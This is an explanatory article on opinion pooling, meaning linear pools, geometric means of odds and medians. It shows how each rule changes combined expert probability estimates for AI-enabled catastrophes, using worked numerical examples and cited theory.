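# How the choice of pooling rule changes combined probability estimates for AI catastrophes

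## Expert probabilities, odds and chains of harm steps

A pooling rule is a formula that combines several experts' probabilities for the same event into one. In discussions of AI, "catastrophe" usually covers events such as an epidemic that someone starts with an AI system's help, a cyberattack that brings down a national power grid, or humanity's loss of control over AI systems. Experts' probabilities for such events can differ by factors of thousands or even millions. When they differ that much, two reasonable pooling rules can give results that differ by a factor of ten or more.

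### Why the figures come from experts

An insurer can check a model of flood damage against flood records. No one can check a model of AI catastrophes this way because, as Jackson, Raman and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), the events have not happened and good records of near misses do not exist. Benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which developers test AI systems, do not replace the missing records. A high score can indicate a dangerous capability, but it gives little idea of how likely anyone is to use it and succeed.

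Analysts therefore use expert elicitation, a set of formal methods for obtaining probabilities from specialists. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) treats the results as "degrees of belief" that can be revised as new information comes in. These are not measured frequencies, so if one expert answers 1% and another answers 0.001%, nobody can show that either is wrong. Past performance offers little help in choosing between them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasts about AI that would match human abilities across the board, notes that even people who know AI systems well have no track record on that question, and that their answers change with how it is framed.

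Some studies ask each expert for one final probability. A 2023 survey, for example, asked AI researchers how probable it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which adapted the question for an audience at Harvard, reports that the 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The combined estimate is therefore more than three times as high when the answers are pooled by mean rather than by median.

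Other studies split the catastrophe into a chain of events, called harm steps, that must all happen for it to occur. Experts estimate the probability of each step, conditional on the earlier steps having happened.

### Probability, odds and log-odds

The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*), the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. A probability of 10% corresponds to odds of 1 to 9. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. They are zero at a probability of 50%, negative below that, and fall without limit as the probability approaches zero. The probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds.

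| Probability | In words | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 2 | 1 to 1 | 0.00 |
| 10% | 1 in 10 | 1 to 9 | −2.20 |
| 1% | 1 in 100 | 1 to 99 | −4.60 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 to 999 | −6.91 |
| 0.01% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 to 9,999 | −9.21 |
| 0.001% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 to 99,999 | −11.51 |
| 0.0001% | 1 in 1 million | 1 to 999,999 | −13.82 |
| 0.00001% | 1 in 10 million | 1 to 9,999,999 | −16.12 |

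From 10% downwards, each row is one decade, or a factor of ten in probability, below the row above it. Estimates from 0.01% to 10% therefore span three decades, and at these low levels each decade lowers the log-odds by about 2.3. Risk analysts often work in such steps. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) sorts scenarios into likelihood levels a factor of ten apart and gives everyday examples for each. The examples also show how easily intuition errs at low probabilities. The paper places throwing a double six three times in a row in the band from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, but the probability is 1 in 46,656, more than a decade and a half below the bottom of that band.

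The gap between 1% and 0.001% is just under one percentage point, about the same as the gap between 50% and 49%. In log-odds, however, the first gap is 6.9 and the second is 0.04. Log-odds are useful because they show how much evidence it takes to move from one probability to another. By Bayes' rule, new evidence multiplies the odds by a fixed ratio, which is how likely the evidence would be if the event were going to happen, divided by how likely it would be otherwise. An expert needs a ratio of only 1.04 to move from 49% to 50%, but moving from 0.001% to 1% takes evidence about a thousand times likelier in a world heading for catastrophe than in one that is not.

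For counting expected deaths, though, the probability scale is the natural one, because expected harm is proportional to probability. Changing a sceptical expert's estimate from 1% to 0.001% barely lowers an average taken on the probability scale, but it has a large effect on one taken on the log-odds scale. This difference leads to the large disagreements between pooling rules on AI risk.

### One expert and three harm steps

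Take an invented case of misuse. Expert A must judge the probability that, within a year, a hostile group uses an AI system to cause a large epidemic, and splits the event into three harm steps:

- the group tries: 20%
- it succeeds in releasing a pathogen, given that it tries: 5%
- the harm spreads widely, given a successful release: 10%

The probability of the whole chain is the product, 0.20 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

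Because the second question says "given that", the 5% refers only to cases in which the group has already tried. If Expert A had misread the question as asking for the overall chance of a successful release this year, the consistent answer would have been 20% of 5%, or 1%. Multiplying that 1% by the 20% would count the attempt twice and give 0.02% for the whole chain, which is five times too low.

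Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use the same product for their scenarios, with each probability conditional on the success of the earlier steps. To estimate risk, they multiply this product by how often someone starts the chain and by the size of the harm at the end. Where several independent routes lead to the same outcome, they calculate the chance that at least one works. The companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), applies the method to cyberattacks and takes its steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics.

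How finely to divide the chain is a matter of judgment. A narrow step is easier to estimate and may match a particular benchmark. But Murray and colleagues concede that detailed steps inevitably omit some real routes to the harm, which an expert judging the event as a whole might have implicitly included. Experts may also picture different mechanisms behind the same step, so that the combined estimate describes no coherent scenario. Steps may also depend on each other. Jackson and colleagues observe that an AI system useful for writing malware is probably useful for evading detection too, yet most current models assume that their parameters are independent.

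Multiplying the steps in a chain can also widen disagreement between experts. Suppose Expert B answers the same three questions with 50%, 40% and 50%. These figures are 2.5, 8 and 5 times A's, differences that two informed people might well have, but B's product is 10%, a hundred times A's. The differences partly cancel if each expert is more worried than the other about some steps, but they compound if one is more worried about every step. If one expert's probability is twice the other's at each of ten steps, their products differ by a factor of about a thousand.

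### The pooling problem

When *n* experts give probabilities *p*₁, …, *pₙ* for one event, a pooling rule is a function *F* that combines these into a single probability, *F*(*p*₁, …, *pₙ*). In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, Dietrich and List (2014) treat the more general problem in which each expert assigns probabilities to every event under consideration. They remark that the problem has no obvious answer once the experts disagree even mildly.

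Among the main pooling rules, the linear pool takes the weighted arithmetic mean of the experts' probabilities, while the geometric mean of odds averages their log-odds and converts the result back into a probability. Medians and trimmed means limit the influence of extreme answers, by taking the middle answer or by dropping the highest and lowest before averaging. Extremizing moves the pooled log-odds further from a chosen starting point by multiplying their distance from it by a factor above 1. Performance weights give more influence to experts who did better on test questions with known answers. Dietrich and List also discuss multiplicative pooling, which multiplies the experts' probabilities instead of averaging them. They consider it suited to experts who each hold private information.

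In their own illustration, three climate experts assign probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 to a rise in global temperature. The linear pool, the median and the geometric mean of odds all give 0.5, because the answers lie symmetrically around one half. AI catastrophe estimates are lopsided, with most near zero and a few far higher, so the rules give different results. Symmetric examples can therefore make the choice of rule look less important than it is for these estimates.

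### Discussion before pooling

Experts can also narrow their differences by exchanging arguments, and studies of AI risk often have them do so. The classic procedure is the Delphi method, developed at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, lists three features. Participants answer questionnaires anonymously. They repeat this over several rounds, with controlled feedback about the group's answers between rounds. The group's opinion is then "an appropriate aggregate of individual opinions on the final round". Delphi therefore requires a pooling rule but does not specify which one.

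Dalkey preferred questionnaires to a meeting partly because of the results of ten experiments with students at the University of California, Los Angeles. Face-to-face discussion made group estimates less accurate more often than not, while anonymous feedback more often than not improved them. The experiments used almanac questions, with answers the experimenters could look up, so the results apply to AI catastrophes only by analogy. An earlier paper, *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968), described a pronounced convergence of opinion in most cases, chiefly between the first and second rounds.

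In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts, the typical scores for expected harm clustered together, but participants still disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophic outcomes. They disagreed more on subjects such as misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend), where there is no historical rate on which to base an estimate.

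The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a modified Delphi procedure that does not aim for consensus. Experts study the question and answer privately, discuss the group's first answers with a facilitator, and then answer privately again. The analyst combines the second set of answers mathematically. In *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, Hemming, Burgman and colleagues give the example of a panel estimating the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. In the first round, all but one of the experts answered 0.50 or less, but the remaining expert's answer raised the arithmetic mean to 10.16. After discussion, three experts changed their estimates and the mean fell to 0.32, closer to the true value of 0.14. Discussion greatly improved the estimate, but part of the first-round error came from using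 the mean, since the median could not have been above 0.50.

Studies that follow the IDEA protocol still have to choose a pooling rule at the end. Hemming and colleagues average the experts' lower bounds, best guesses and upper bounds separately. Murray and colleagues fit probability distributions to each expert's answers. A computer then repeatedly picks an expert at random, with equal chances, and draws values for all the steps from that expert's distributions alone. The result is a mixture, which is a linear pool of whole distributions.

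### Two experts, 10% and 0.1%

Expert B's chain came to a probability of 10% and Expert A's to 0.1%. Averaging the two probabilities gives 5.05%. Averaging their log-odds, −2.20 and −6.91, gives −4.55, which converts back to a probability of about 1.04%. The first pooled estimate is nearly five times the second, even though both weight the experts equally.

For chains, the result also depends on when the analyst pools. Multiplying each expert's own steps and then averaging the two products gives 5.05%. Drawing every step from a single expert preserves this order. Averaging the experts' answers at each step first gives 35%, 22.5% and 30%, whose product is about 2.4%. This is less than half as large because it mixes A's low answers with B's high ones in a single chain, and so ignores that B is more worried than A at every step.

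If Expert A lowers their estimate from 0.1% to 0.001%, the average of the probabilities falls from 5.05% to just over 5.00%. The average of the log-odds, converted back to a probability, falls from 1.04% to about 0.11%, so the first pooled figure is now nearly fifty times the second.

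## Averaging the probabilities

The linear pool multiplies each expert's probability by a weight and adds up the results:

*F*(*p*₁, …, *pₙ*) = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *wₙpₙ*

No weight is negative, and the weights sum to one. With equal weights of 1/*n*, the pool is the ordinary average. *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2024) gives the example of three epidemiologists who put the chance of eradicating polio by 2030 at 20%, 60% and 70%. Equal weights give 50%. If the third expert does not work directly on polio, an analyst might assign that expert a weight of one fifth and the others two fifths each, which lowers the result to 46%.

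This formula is exactly right if one expert has the correct probability, nobody knows which expert it is, and *wᵢ* is the chance that it is expert *i*. The overall probability of the event is then the sum of the experts' answers, each multiplied by that expert's chance of being right. This sum is the linear pool, which on this reading is a mixture like the one in Murray and colleagues' simulations of AI misuse. Reactor safety studies have pooled experts in the same way.

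The story assumes that the answers don't reveal which expert is right, so the analyst keeps the same weights after reading them. It also assumes that the other experts know nothing that would improve the right expert's answer. Both assumptions are plausible when experts reason from incompatible premises, for example about whether advanced AI systems would seek power. They are less plausible when the panel's members have heard one another's arguments and already taken them into account.

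### The floor

Because no term in the sum can be negative, the pool can never be lower than any single term:

*F* ≥ *wᵢpᵢ* for every expert *i*

If one of ten equally weighted experts answers 50%, the pooled probability is at least 5%, whatever the other nine answer. It is 5% if they all answer zero and 5.0009% if they all answer 0.001%. To bring it below 1% without changing that expert's answer, the analyst would have to cut the expert's weight below 2%, which with equal weights requires a panel of more than fifty.

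Sceptics have much less influence on the average than experts who give high probabilities. If nine experts give the same probability and one gives zero, the average is only 10% lower than the figure the nine gave. If nine give 0.001% and one gives 50%, the average is about 5%, roughly 5,000 times the figure the nine gave.

### Grouping the outcomes

Two hypothetical experts estimate the chances of an epidemic and a power grid collapse, each caused with the help of AI. One gives the epidemic 10% and the grid collapse 0.1%, and the other gives the reverse. For simplicity, the example assumes that the two events cannot both happen, so both experts put the chance of one or the other at 10.1%. The linear pool gives 5.05% for each event, which adds up to 10.1%. Averaging the log-odds gives about 1.04% for each, or 2.1% in total, about a fifth of the figure both experts agree on. If the analyst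 had asked only about the combined event, averaging the log-odds would also have given 10.1%.

An analyst can scale the pooled figures for all the outcomes, including "neither", so that they sum to one, but the result still depends on how the outcomes are grouped. In an example from Elkin and Pettigrew, two forecasters both give rain a 50% chance, but one splits this into one sixth for heavy rain and one third for light rain, and the other reverses the two figures. A scaled geometric average puts the chance of rain at about 48.5% if the outcomes are heavy rain, light rain and no rain, but at 50% if they are just rain and no rain. The linear pool gives 50% in both cases.

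Dietrich and List trace this merit to a property called eventwise independence, meaning that the pooled probability of an event depends only on the experts' probabilities for that event. McConway proved in 1981 that this is equivalent to getting the same pooled probability whichever other events are on the list. Adding other catastrophes to the questionnaire therefore can't shift the pooled figure for the first one. If there are more than two possible outcomes, and the pool must adopt any opinions the experts all share, only linear pools have this property. This result doesn't settle how to pool answers to a single yes-or-no question, which has just two outcomes, but it does apply once someone splits the catastrophe into kinds.

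This property holds only if each expert's weight is the same for every event. An analyst who gives a virologist more weight on the epidemic and a security engineer more weight on the grid may get probabilities that do not sum correctly. The property also does not extend to harm steps, whose probabilities multiply, so the result still depends on whether the analyst pools before or after multiplying.

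### Expected losses

Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 billion. Expert A's 0.1% implies an expected loss of $100 million, and Expert B's 10% implies $10 billion. The average of these losses is $5.05 billion. Averaging the probabilities first gives 5.05% and the same expected loss, because expected loss is proportional to probability. With an expected loss of $5.05 billion, a safeguard that removes the risk for $2 billion is worth buying. Averaging the log-odds instead gives 1.04%, an expected loss of $1.04 billion, so the safeguard looks too expensive.

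The shortcut fails if the experts also disagree about the size of the loss. If A expects a catastrophe to cost $10 billion and B expects $1 trillion, their expected losses average about $50 billion. Multiplying the average probability by the average cost gives only about $25 billion, because B gives both the higher probability and the higher cost.

### A bet and a lifespan

The choice of pooling rule can change which option looks better. For example, one option is worth 10 for certain, and another is worth 500 if some event happens and nothing otherwise. Two experts put the event's probability at 10% and 0.1%. With the linear pool, the probability is 5.05% and the gamble's expected value is about 25, so the gamble is better. With the average of the log-odds, its expected value is about 5, so the certain 10 is better.

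If the second expert instead answers 0.0000001%, the linear pool barely moves and the gamble is still worth 25. The log-odds average falls to about 0.001%, which would make the gamble a bad choice even if the prize were 500,000. With an answer of exactly zero, the log-odds average would rule out the gamble at any prize. But turning down a prize of 500,000 for a certain 10 is hard to defend if there is an even chance that the first expert's one-in-ten estimate is right.

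If a well-calibrated expert really would bet at a billion to one, the expert must know something, and the analyst should listen. But specialists sometimes calculate a tiny probability from a model and report it without allowing for the chance that the model is wrong.

The next case points the other way. Two experts put an institution's annual chance of failing at 10% and 0.1%, and the value at stake is proportional to how long it lasts. With a constant annual chance *p* of failure, the expected lifespan is 1/*p* years, so one expert expects 10 years and the other 1,000. If one of them is right and each is equally likely to be, the expected lifespan is the average of the two, 505 years, which is what a constant annual chance of 0.198% would give. Both pooling rules give much shorter lifespans. The linear pool of 5.05% gives 19.8 years. The log-odds average of 1.04% gives about 96 years, which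 looks more sensible given the experts' estimates but is still far below 505.

The mixture reading still holds in this case, but using 5.05% for every year is a mistake. Each year that the institution survives is evidence for the optimistic expert, so the pooled annual probability should fall, reaching about 1.2% after twenty years without a failure. The same mistake is easy to make with AI. If experts put the annual probability of a catastrophe at 10% and 0.1%, the average of their probabilities for a century without one is about 45%, whereas compounding the pooled 5.05% over a hundred years gives 0.6%.

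The two cases suggest calculating the payoff under each expert's probability and averaging the payoffs. When the payoff is proportional to the probability, as in the bet, this is equivalent to averaging the probabilities. When the payoff is inversely proportional to the probability, as with the lifespan, the equivalent single probability is the harmonic mean, which lies much closer to the lowest estimate. An analyst who publishes one pooled probability for all purposes will mislead some of the people who use it.

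### Mennen's argument

Alex Mennen's online essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the linear pool as the better quick method for someone who has several estimates and no idea which source to trust. He argues partly from the mixture reading and partly from a version of the grouping problem. In his example, three experts consider events A, B and C, exactly one of which must happen. Each expert gives a different event 50% and the other two 25% each. Averaging the log-odds gives every event about 32.5%, so the probabilities add up to less than 100%. Mennen concludes that this method is not correct under any conditions.

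A reader proposed scaling the probabilities of A, B and C up to one third each. Mennen replied that the probability of A would then rise from 32.5% to 33.3% only because someone had also asked about B and C.

Mennen also challenges the main argument for averaging log-odds, which is that it gives substantial weight to very small probabilities. A very small probability need not rest on strong evidence. For example, an ordinary expert will give every possible sequence of the next twenty coin flips a probability of about one in a million. An expert who gives one particular sequence 10% is claiming to know something remarkable. Similarly, if few people would expect a catastrophe by default, a 10% estimate may be the one that needs evidence. Mennen adds that an unreliable source can move an average of probabilities by only a limited amount, but can move an average of log-odds without limit.

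Readers tested the argument with counterexamples. In one, nine people estimate the chance of winning a lottery with random numbers at 1 in 100 million, and a tenth says 1 in 10. The average is about 1 in 100, which would make the ticket a bargain. Another reader replied with the chance of catching, within a year, a virus that contains a given genetic sequence. Nine people base their estimate on the length of the sequence and say 1 in 100 million. The tenth looks it up, finds it in every known variant of the virus that causes Covid-19, and says 1 in 10. The ten numbers are the same as in the lottery case, but here the high estimate is the one to trust, so no rule that uses only the numbers can get both cases right.

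A simulation gave stronger evidence against Mennen's claim. The simulated probability of an event starts at 50% and drifts as news arrives. Each expert sees the probability at a random moment and reports it accurately, but nobody knows who looked last. Averaging the log-odds beat averaging the probabilities across a wide range of settings, and its advantage grew as the probability became more volatile. Experts who look later tend to see figures further from 50%, and averaging the log-odds gives those figures more influence. Mennen at first thought the simulated experts were overconfident, but later accepted that he had misread the set-up.

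So "no conditions" was too strong. But the simulation's result depends a good deal on its starting probability of 50%. If the probability starts near zero, the expert who has seen the most news may well be the one whose estimate has risen to 10%, and it is less clear that averaging log-odds would give that expert more weight.

### New evidence

The linear pool lacks external Bayesianity, the property that pooling and then updating on shared evidence gives the same result as updating and then pooling. In the three-step epidemic example, A and B put the chance that the hostile group tries at 20% and 50%, and the chance of the whole chain at 0.1% and 10%. Suppose everyone learns that the group is trying. If the analyst pools first, the averages are 35% for the attempt and 5.05% for the whole chain, so the updated probability of catastrophe is 5.05% divided by 35%, or 14.4%. If the experts update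 first, their probabilities become 0.5% and 20%, which average 10.25%.

Elkin and Pettigrew cite a theorem, published by Madansky in 1964, which implies that a linear pool can avoid such conflicts in every case only by giving one expert all the weight. They do not find this very damaging. If two equally expert racegoers disagreed about whether a horse had probably won yesterday, and the newspaper reports that it did, the one who thought it likely has the better record and deserves more weight today. Raiffa showed in 1968 how to calculate the new weights, by multiplying each expert's weight by the probability that expert gave to the evidence and then rescaling the weights to sum to one. In the epidemic example, this raises B's weight from 50% to 71% and lowers A's to 29%, and the pool of their updated answers is 14.4%, the same as before.

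This is Bayes' rule applied to the question of which expert is right, so it fits the mixture reading well. In practice, though, the analyst needs to know how probable each expert thought the evidence was beforehand, and a survey that asks only for one final figure does not collect that. Dietrich and List are more critical of linear pooling. They argue that one can justify it as a fair way to represent a group, but not as the best use of what its members know.

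### Underconfidence

A forecaster is calibrated if events they give a 10% probability happen about 10% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, showed that a weighted average of calibrated forecasts is itself calibrated only if the forecasts are identical or one of them has all the weight.

In an example from Mennen's essay, an event has a base rate of 10%, and two experts find independent evidence that leads each of them to estimate 25%. Each piece of evidence triples the odds, from 1:9 to 1:3. Someone with both pieces would triple the odds twice and reach even odds, or 50%, but averaging the experts' probabilities gives 25%.

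More generally, when an expert is calibrated, the covariance between their forecasts and the outcomes equals the variance of their forecasts. When several experts' forecasts are averaged, the pool's covariance with the outcomes equals the average of the experts' covariances, but its variance is lower than the average of their variances because the variations in their forecasts partly cancel. So when the pool moves one percentage point away from the base rate, the true frequency moves by more than one point on average.

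*A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) puts the pool's underconfidence at twice the expected disagreement among the forecasts. But disagreement also helps the pool's accuracy. Elkin and Pettigrew show that, for squared error and equal weights, the pool's error equals the experts' average error minus the spread of their answers around the pool. So whenever the experts differ, the pool has a lower error than an expert picked at random would have on average, even though the pool is underconfident.

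An underconfident pool is too close to the base rate, so it can be either too high or too low. In the example above, it was too low by half. Nobody knows the base rate for AI catastrophes, so an analyst cannot use the theorem to decide whether to raise or lower a linear pool of AI estimates.

Besides, it assumes calibrated experts. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) points out that real forecasts are seldom calibrated. When experts' distributions are too narrow, the extra spread from mixing them helps, which partly explains why the linear pool has worked well in so many applications. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of research, warns that the spread may become excessive as the forecasts diverge.

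Ranjan and Gneiting correct the linear pool's calibration by passing the pooled probability through an adjustable curve. Fitting the curve requires a record of forecasts and outcomes. No such record exists for AI catastrophes, so an analyst would have to borrow the correction from other kinds of questions.

### The highest answers

In the panel of ten with one answer of 50% and nine of 0.001%, the single high answer accounts for more than 99.9% of the average. High answers also contribute disproportionately to the mean in large surveys, though to a lesser degree. The 2023 survey of AI researchers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. At least half the respondents answered 5% or less, so that half contributed at most 2.5 percentage points to the mean. The other half contributed at least 13.7 points, which means their own average was above 27%.

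Giving high answers this much influence is appropriate for estimating expected losses, since most of the expected harm lies in the cases where the worried experts are right. It is a weakness if a high answer is careless or strategic. For a rare event, one careless answer among ten can raise the pooled probability by several orders of magnitude, so Mennen's assurance that no unreliable source can move the average too far holds only in percentage points.

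Elkin and Pettigrew offer another argument for linear pools, based on accuracy. If a pooled opinion is not a weighted average of the experts' opinions, there is always some alternative that every expert expects to be more accurate. For a single event, this rules out only figures below the lowest answer or above the highest, because any figure in between is a weighted average for some choice of weights. Averaging the log-odds of 10% and 0.1% gives 1.04%, which is also the linear pool that gives Expert B a weight of about 9.5%. An analyst who accepts the mixture reading and still prefers 1.04% is therefore treating B as about a tenth as likely as A to be right.

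## Averaging the log-odds

An analyst who prefers 1.04% to 5.05% for Experts A and B needs a different picture of what the experts know. The usual one treats each answer as a summary of evidence, not as a theory that is either right or wrong. Evidence adds up on the log-odds scale, so this rule takes its average there:

ln(*F*/(1 − *F*)) = *w*₁ ln(*p*₁/(1 − *p*₁)) + … + *wₙ* ln(*pₙ*/(1 − *pₙ*))

The weights again sum to one. With equal weights, the pooled odds are the geometric mean of the experts' odds, which is the *n*th root of their product. A's odds are 1 to 999 and B's are 1 to 9. Their product is 1/8,991, and its square root is about 1/94.8. The pooled odds are therefore about 1 to 94.8, a probability of 1.04%.

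The choice of pooling rule hardly matters in the middle of the probability scale. If four experts answer 10%, 30%, 40% and 90%, the geometric mean of odds gives 42.2% and the linear pool gives 42.5%.

### Probabilities or odds

If the analyst takes the geometric mean of the probabilities instead of the odds, the pooled risk depends on whether the experts are asked about a catastrophe or its absence. For A and B, the geometric mean of the probabilities of catastrophe is 1.00%, close to the result from the odds. Their probabilities of no catastrophe are 99.9% and 90%, whose geometric mean is 94.8%. That leaves a 5.2% risk of catastrophe, about five times the first estimate.

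The geometric mean of probabilities averages their logarithms, so a low answer moves it far more than an equally confident high one. The natural logarithm of 1% is −4.6, while that of 99% is −0.01. If two experts answer 1% and 99%, a rule that treats high and low answers alike should return 50%, but the geometric mean is 9.95%. The geometric mean of their probabilities that the event won't happen is also 9.95%, so the two results add up to less than 20% instead of 100%.

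Scaling the two figures to sum to one fixes this. Let *G* be the geometric mean of the experts' probabilities that the event happens, and *H* the geometric mean of their probabilities that it doesn't. The scaled probability is *G*/(*G* + *H*), which corresponds to odds of *G*/*H*. This is the geometric mean of the experts' individual odds, *p*/(1 − *p*). So for a yes-or-no event, averaging the log-odds and normalizing the geometric mean of the probabilities are the same rule, which statisticians call the logarithmic pool.

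### Evidence that everyone shares

Unlike the linear pool, this rule has external Bayesianity, and the proof is short. Write *Lᵢ* for expert *i*'s log-odds. Suppose everyone learns something that is *R* times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as it is otherwise. Bayes' rule multiplies each expert's odds by *R*, so it adds ln *R* to each expert's log-odds. The average of the updated log-odds is

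*w*₁(*L*₁ + ln *R*) + … + *wₙ*(*Lₙ* + ln *R*) = (*w*₁*L*₁ + … + *wₙLₙ*) + ln *R*

because the weights sum to one. The right-hand side is what an analyst gets by pooling first and updating afterwards.

As a check, suppose A and B both see evidence that is ten times as likely if the world is heading for catastrophe as if it is not. Updating on it moves A from 0.1% to 0.99% and B from 10% to 52.6%, and the geometric mean of their new odds gives 9.5%. Pooling first gives odds of 1 to 94.8, and updating then multiplies those odds by ten, which again gives 9.5%. The linear pool gives 26.8% when updating comes first and 34.7% when pooling comes first.

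Genest (1984) proved in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* that, under certain regularity conditions, the logarithmic pool is the only externally Bayesian formula for a group whose members agree on how likely the data are under each hypothesis. In *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*, Genest, McConway and Schervish later described the whole family of externally Bayesian formulas and the conditions under which they reduce to a geometric average.

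Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, note that the logarithmic pool is not the only externally Bayesian rule that adopts any opinion the experts all share, though they consider it arguably the most natural. For a single yes-or-no question, the median is another such rule, because adding the same amount to everyone's log-odds keeps the experts in the same order and moves the median by that amount. External Bayesianity counts against the linear pool, but on a question of this kind it gives no basis for choosing between the geometric mean of odds and the median.

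### When the experts read the news differently

The proof assumes that *R* is the same for everyone, but in the three-step epidemic example it differs between the experts. The news that the hostile group is trying multiplies A's odds of catastrophe by about 5 but B's by only 2.25, because B already thought an attempt fairly likely. If the experts update first, to 0.5% and 20%, the geometric mean of their odds gives a pooled probability of 3.4%. If the analyst pools first, the pooled probabilities are 33.3% for the attempt and 1.04% for the whole chain, which imply 3.1% after the news.

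An analyst can restore the agreement by pooling over three outcomes instead of two: the group never tries, it tries without causing a catastrophe, or it causes one. Both experts then interpret the news the same way, since it rules out the first outcome and leaves the relative odds of the other two unchanged. Updating on the news before or after pooling now gives 3.4%. But the pooled probability of catastrophe before the news rises from 1.04% to 1.08%, although neither expert has changed an answer.

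The proof also assumes that the weights stay fixed. Raiffa's method would raise B's weight to 71% after this news, and with that weight the log-odds average of the updated answers is 7.6%, more than twice the figure for equal weights. An analyst who uses events to learn which expert to trust therefore loses external Bayesianity under this rule. Critics conclude that the property is a defect in any rule that always treats experts equally, because it requires the analyst to ignore what the evidence shows about them. This objection is a good one when the experts' predictions of the evidence differed a lot, but it has little force when they all found the news about equally surprising.

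### Evidence that only some experts have

Suppose the experts start from the same log-odds and each then adds evidence of their own. Averaging their final log-odds gives the starting point plus the average of their evidence. This is correct if they all saw the same evidence. If their evidence is independent, the analyst should add it up instead, because averaging understates its combined strength. In Mennen's example, two experts independently move from 10% to 25%. The geometric mean of odds gives 25%, as does the linear pool, but the right answer is 50%.

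In *Geometric Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg work out how much evidence the rule loses in a simple case. Two people begin with the same opinions about the possible biases of a coin. One sees 70 heads in 100 tosses, and the other sees 30 heads in a different 100. Pooling their probabilities for each possible bias geometrically gives the same result as if one person had seen 50 heads in 100 tosses. Together they have seen 100 heads in 200, so the pool is centered on the right value but reflects only half the evidence. The linear pool does worse here because its distribution has two peaks, one on each side of 50%, while the combined tosses show that the bias is probably close to 50%.

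Baccelli and Stewart's *Support for Geometric Pooling* gives restrictive conditions, including a common starting opinion, under which geometric pooling matches the full Bayesian answer exactly. Pettigrew and Weisberg doubt that this helps much. The match requires each person to report a probability for every possible sequence of tosses, which in effect reveals which tosses they saw. Other pooling rules also match the Bayesian answer in the same cases. And if the two people started from different opinions, the geometric pool blends those opinions as well as the evidence. Experts on AI catastrophes very probably did start from different opinions, so a pooled figure for them is partly an average of those starting opinions.

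### A default and its exception

Advocates of the geometric mean of odds recommend it as the default rule, citing its external Bayesianity and its record in accuracy comparisons. They also argue that the linear pool wastes information because it barely moves when a well-informed sceptic's estimate falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000.

Neyman and Roughgarden make a similar point in *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*, using answers of 0.1% and 50%, which average to about 3% on the log-odds scale and about 25% on the probability scale. They note that the argument depends on calibration. A calibrated forecaster needs strong evidence to report 0.1%, while a report of 50% offers no evidence either way. If the low answer is merely overconfident, averaging the log-odds gives it too much weight.

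The same advocates make an exception for models that rest on mutually exclusive assumptions. One model of the arrival of transformative AI might assume that it will descend from today's language models, and another that it will come from emulating human brains. If only one assumption can hold, the mixture reading applies and the linear pool is the right rule. The geometric mean suits people who have already weighed both possibilities and report an all-things-considered view.

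Experts seldom say which kind of answer they are giving. Someone who puts the risk of losing control of AI at 0.01% may have weighed every argument, or may be reporting what follows if one argument is correct. The second explanation becomes more plausible as disagreement widens, because people who had taken one another's reasons into account would be unlikely to still differ by a factor of a thousand. The exception may therefore apply about as often as the default for AI catastrophes.

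Bates's *'Dissolving' AI Risk* gives a headline estimate of about 1.6% for the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI, using the geometric mean of odds over many simulated forecasts. Bates argues that "means are misleading" when uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude, but readers objected that the average of the probabilities, 9.7%, was the relevant figure. They had the better case if the number is meant as a probability to act on. The simulation assigns a chance to each level of risk the world might have, and these levels are mutually exclusive, so the overall probability is their average weighted by those chances. Worlds where the risk is above 35% have a 7.6% chance and alone contribute at least 2.7 percentage points, more than the whole headline figure. Bates preferred to present the full distribution, in which the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%.

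### The link to scoring rules

A scoring rule grades a forecaster using the probability they reported and what happened. It is proper if forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe. Under the logarithmic rule, the score is the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. Under the quadratic rule, the penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as one if the event happened and zero if it didn't.

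Neyman and Roughgarden showed that a proper scoring rule has a matching pooling method, which gives the largest guaranteed improvement in score over copying an expert picked at random. The matching method is the geometric mean of odds for the logarithmic rule and the linear pool for the quadratic rule.

For a yes-or-no event the reason takes a few lines. Raising the forecast improves the score if the event happens and worsens it if it doesn't, so the guaranteed improvement is largest where the two improvements are equal. With the logarithmic rule, that means

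ln *F* − average of ln *pᵢ* = ln(1 − *F*) − average of ln(1 − *pᵢ*)

Moving the terms in *F* to one side shows that the log-odds of *F* equal the average of the experts' log-odds. With the quadratic rule, the penalties are (1 − *F*)² and *F*². Their difference is 1 − 2*F*, which is linear in *F*, so the same step gives the ordinary average of the experts' probabilities.

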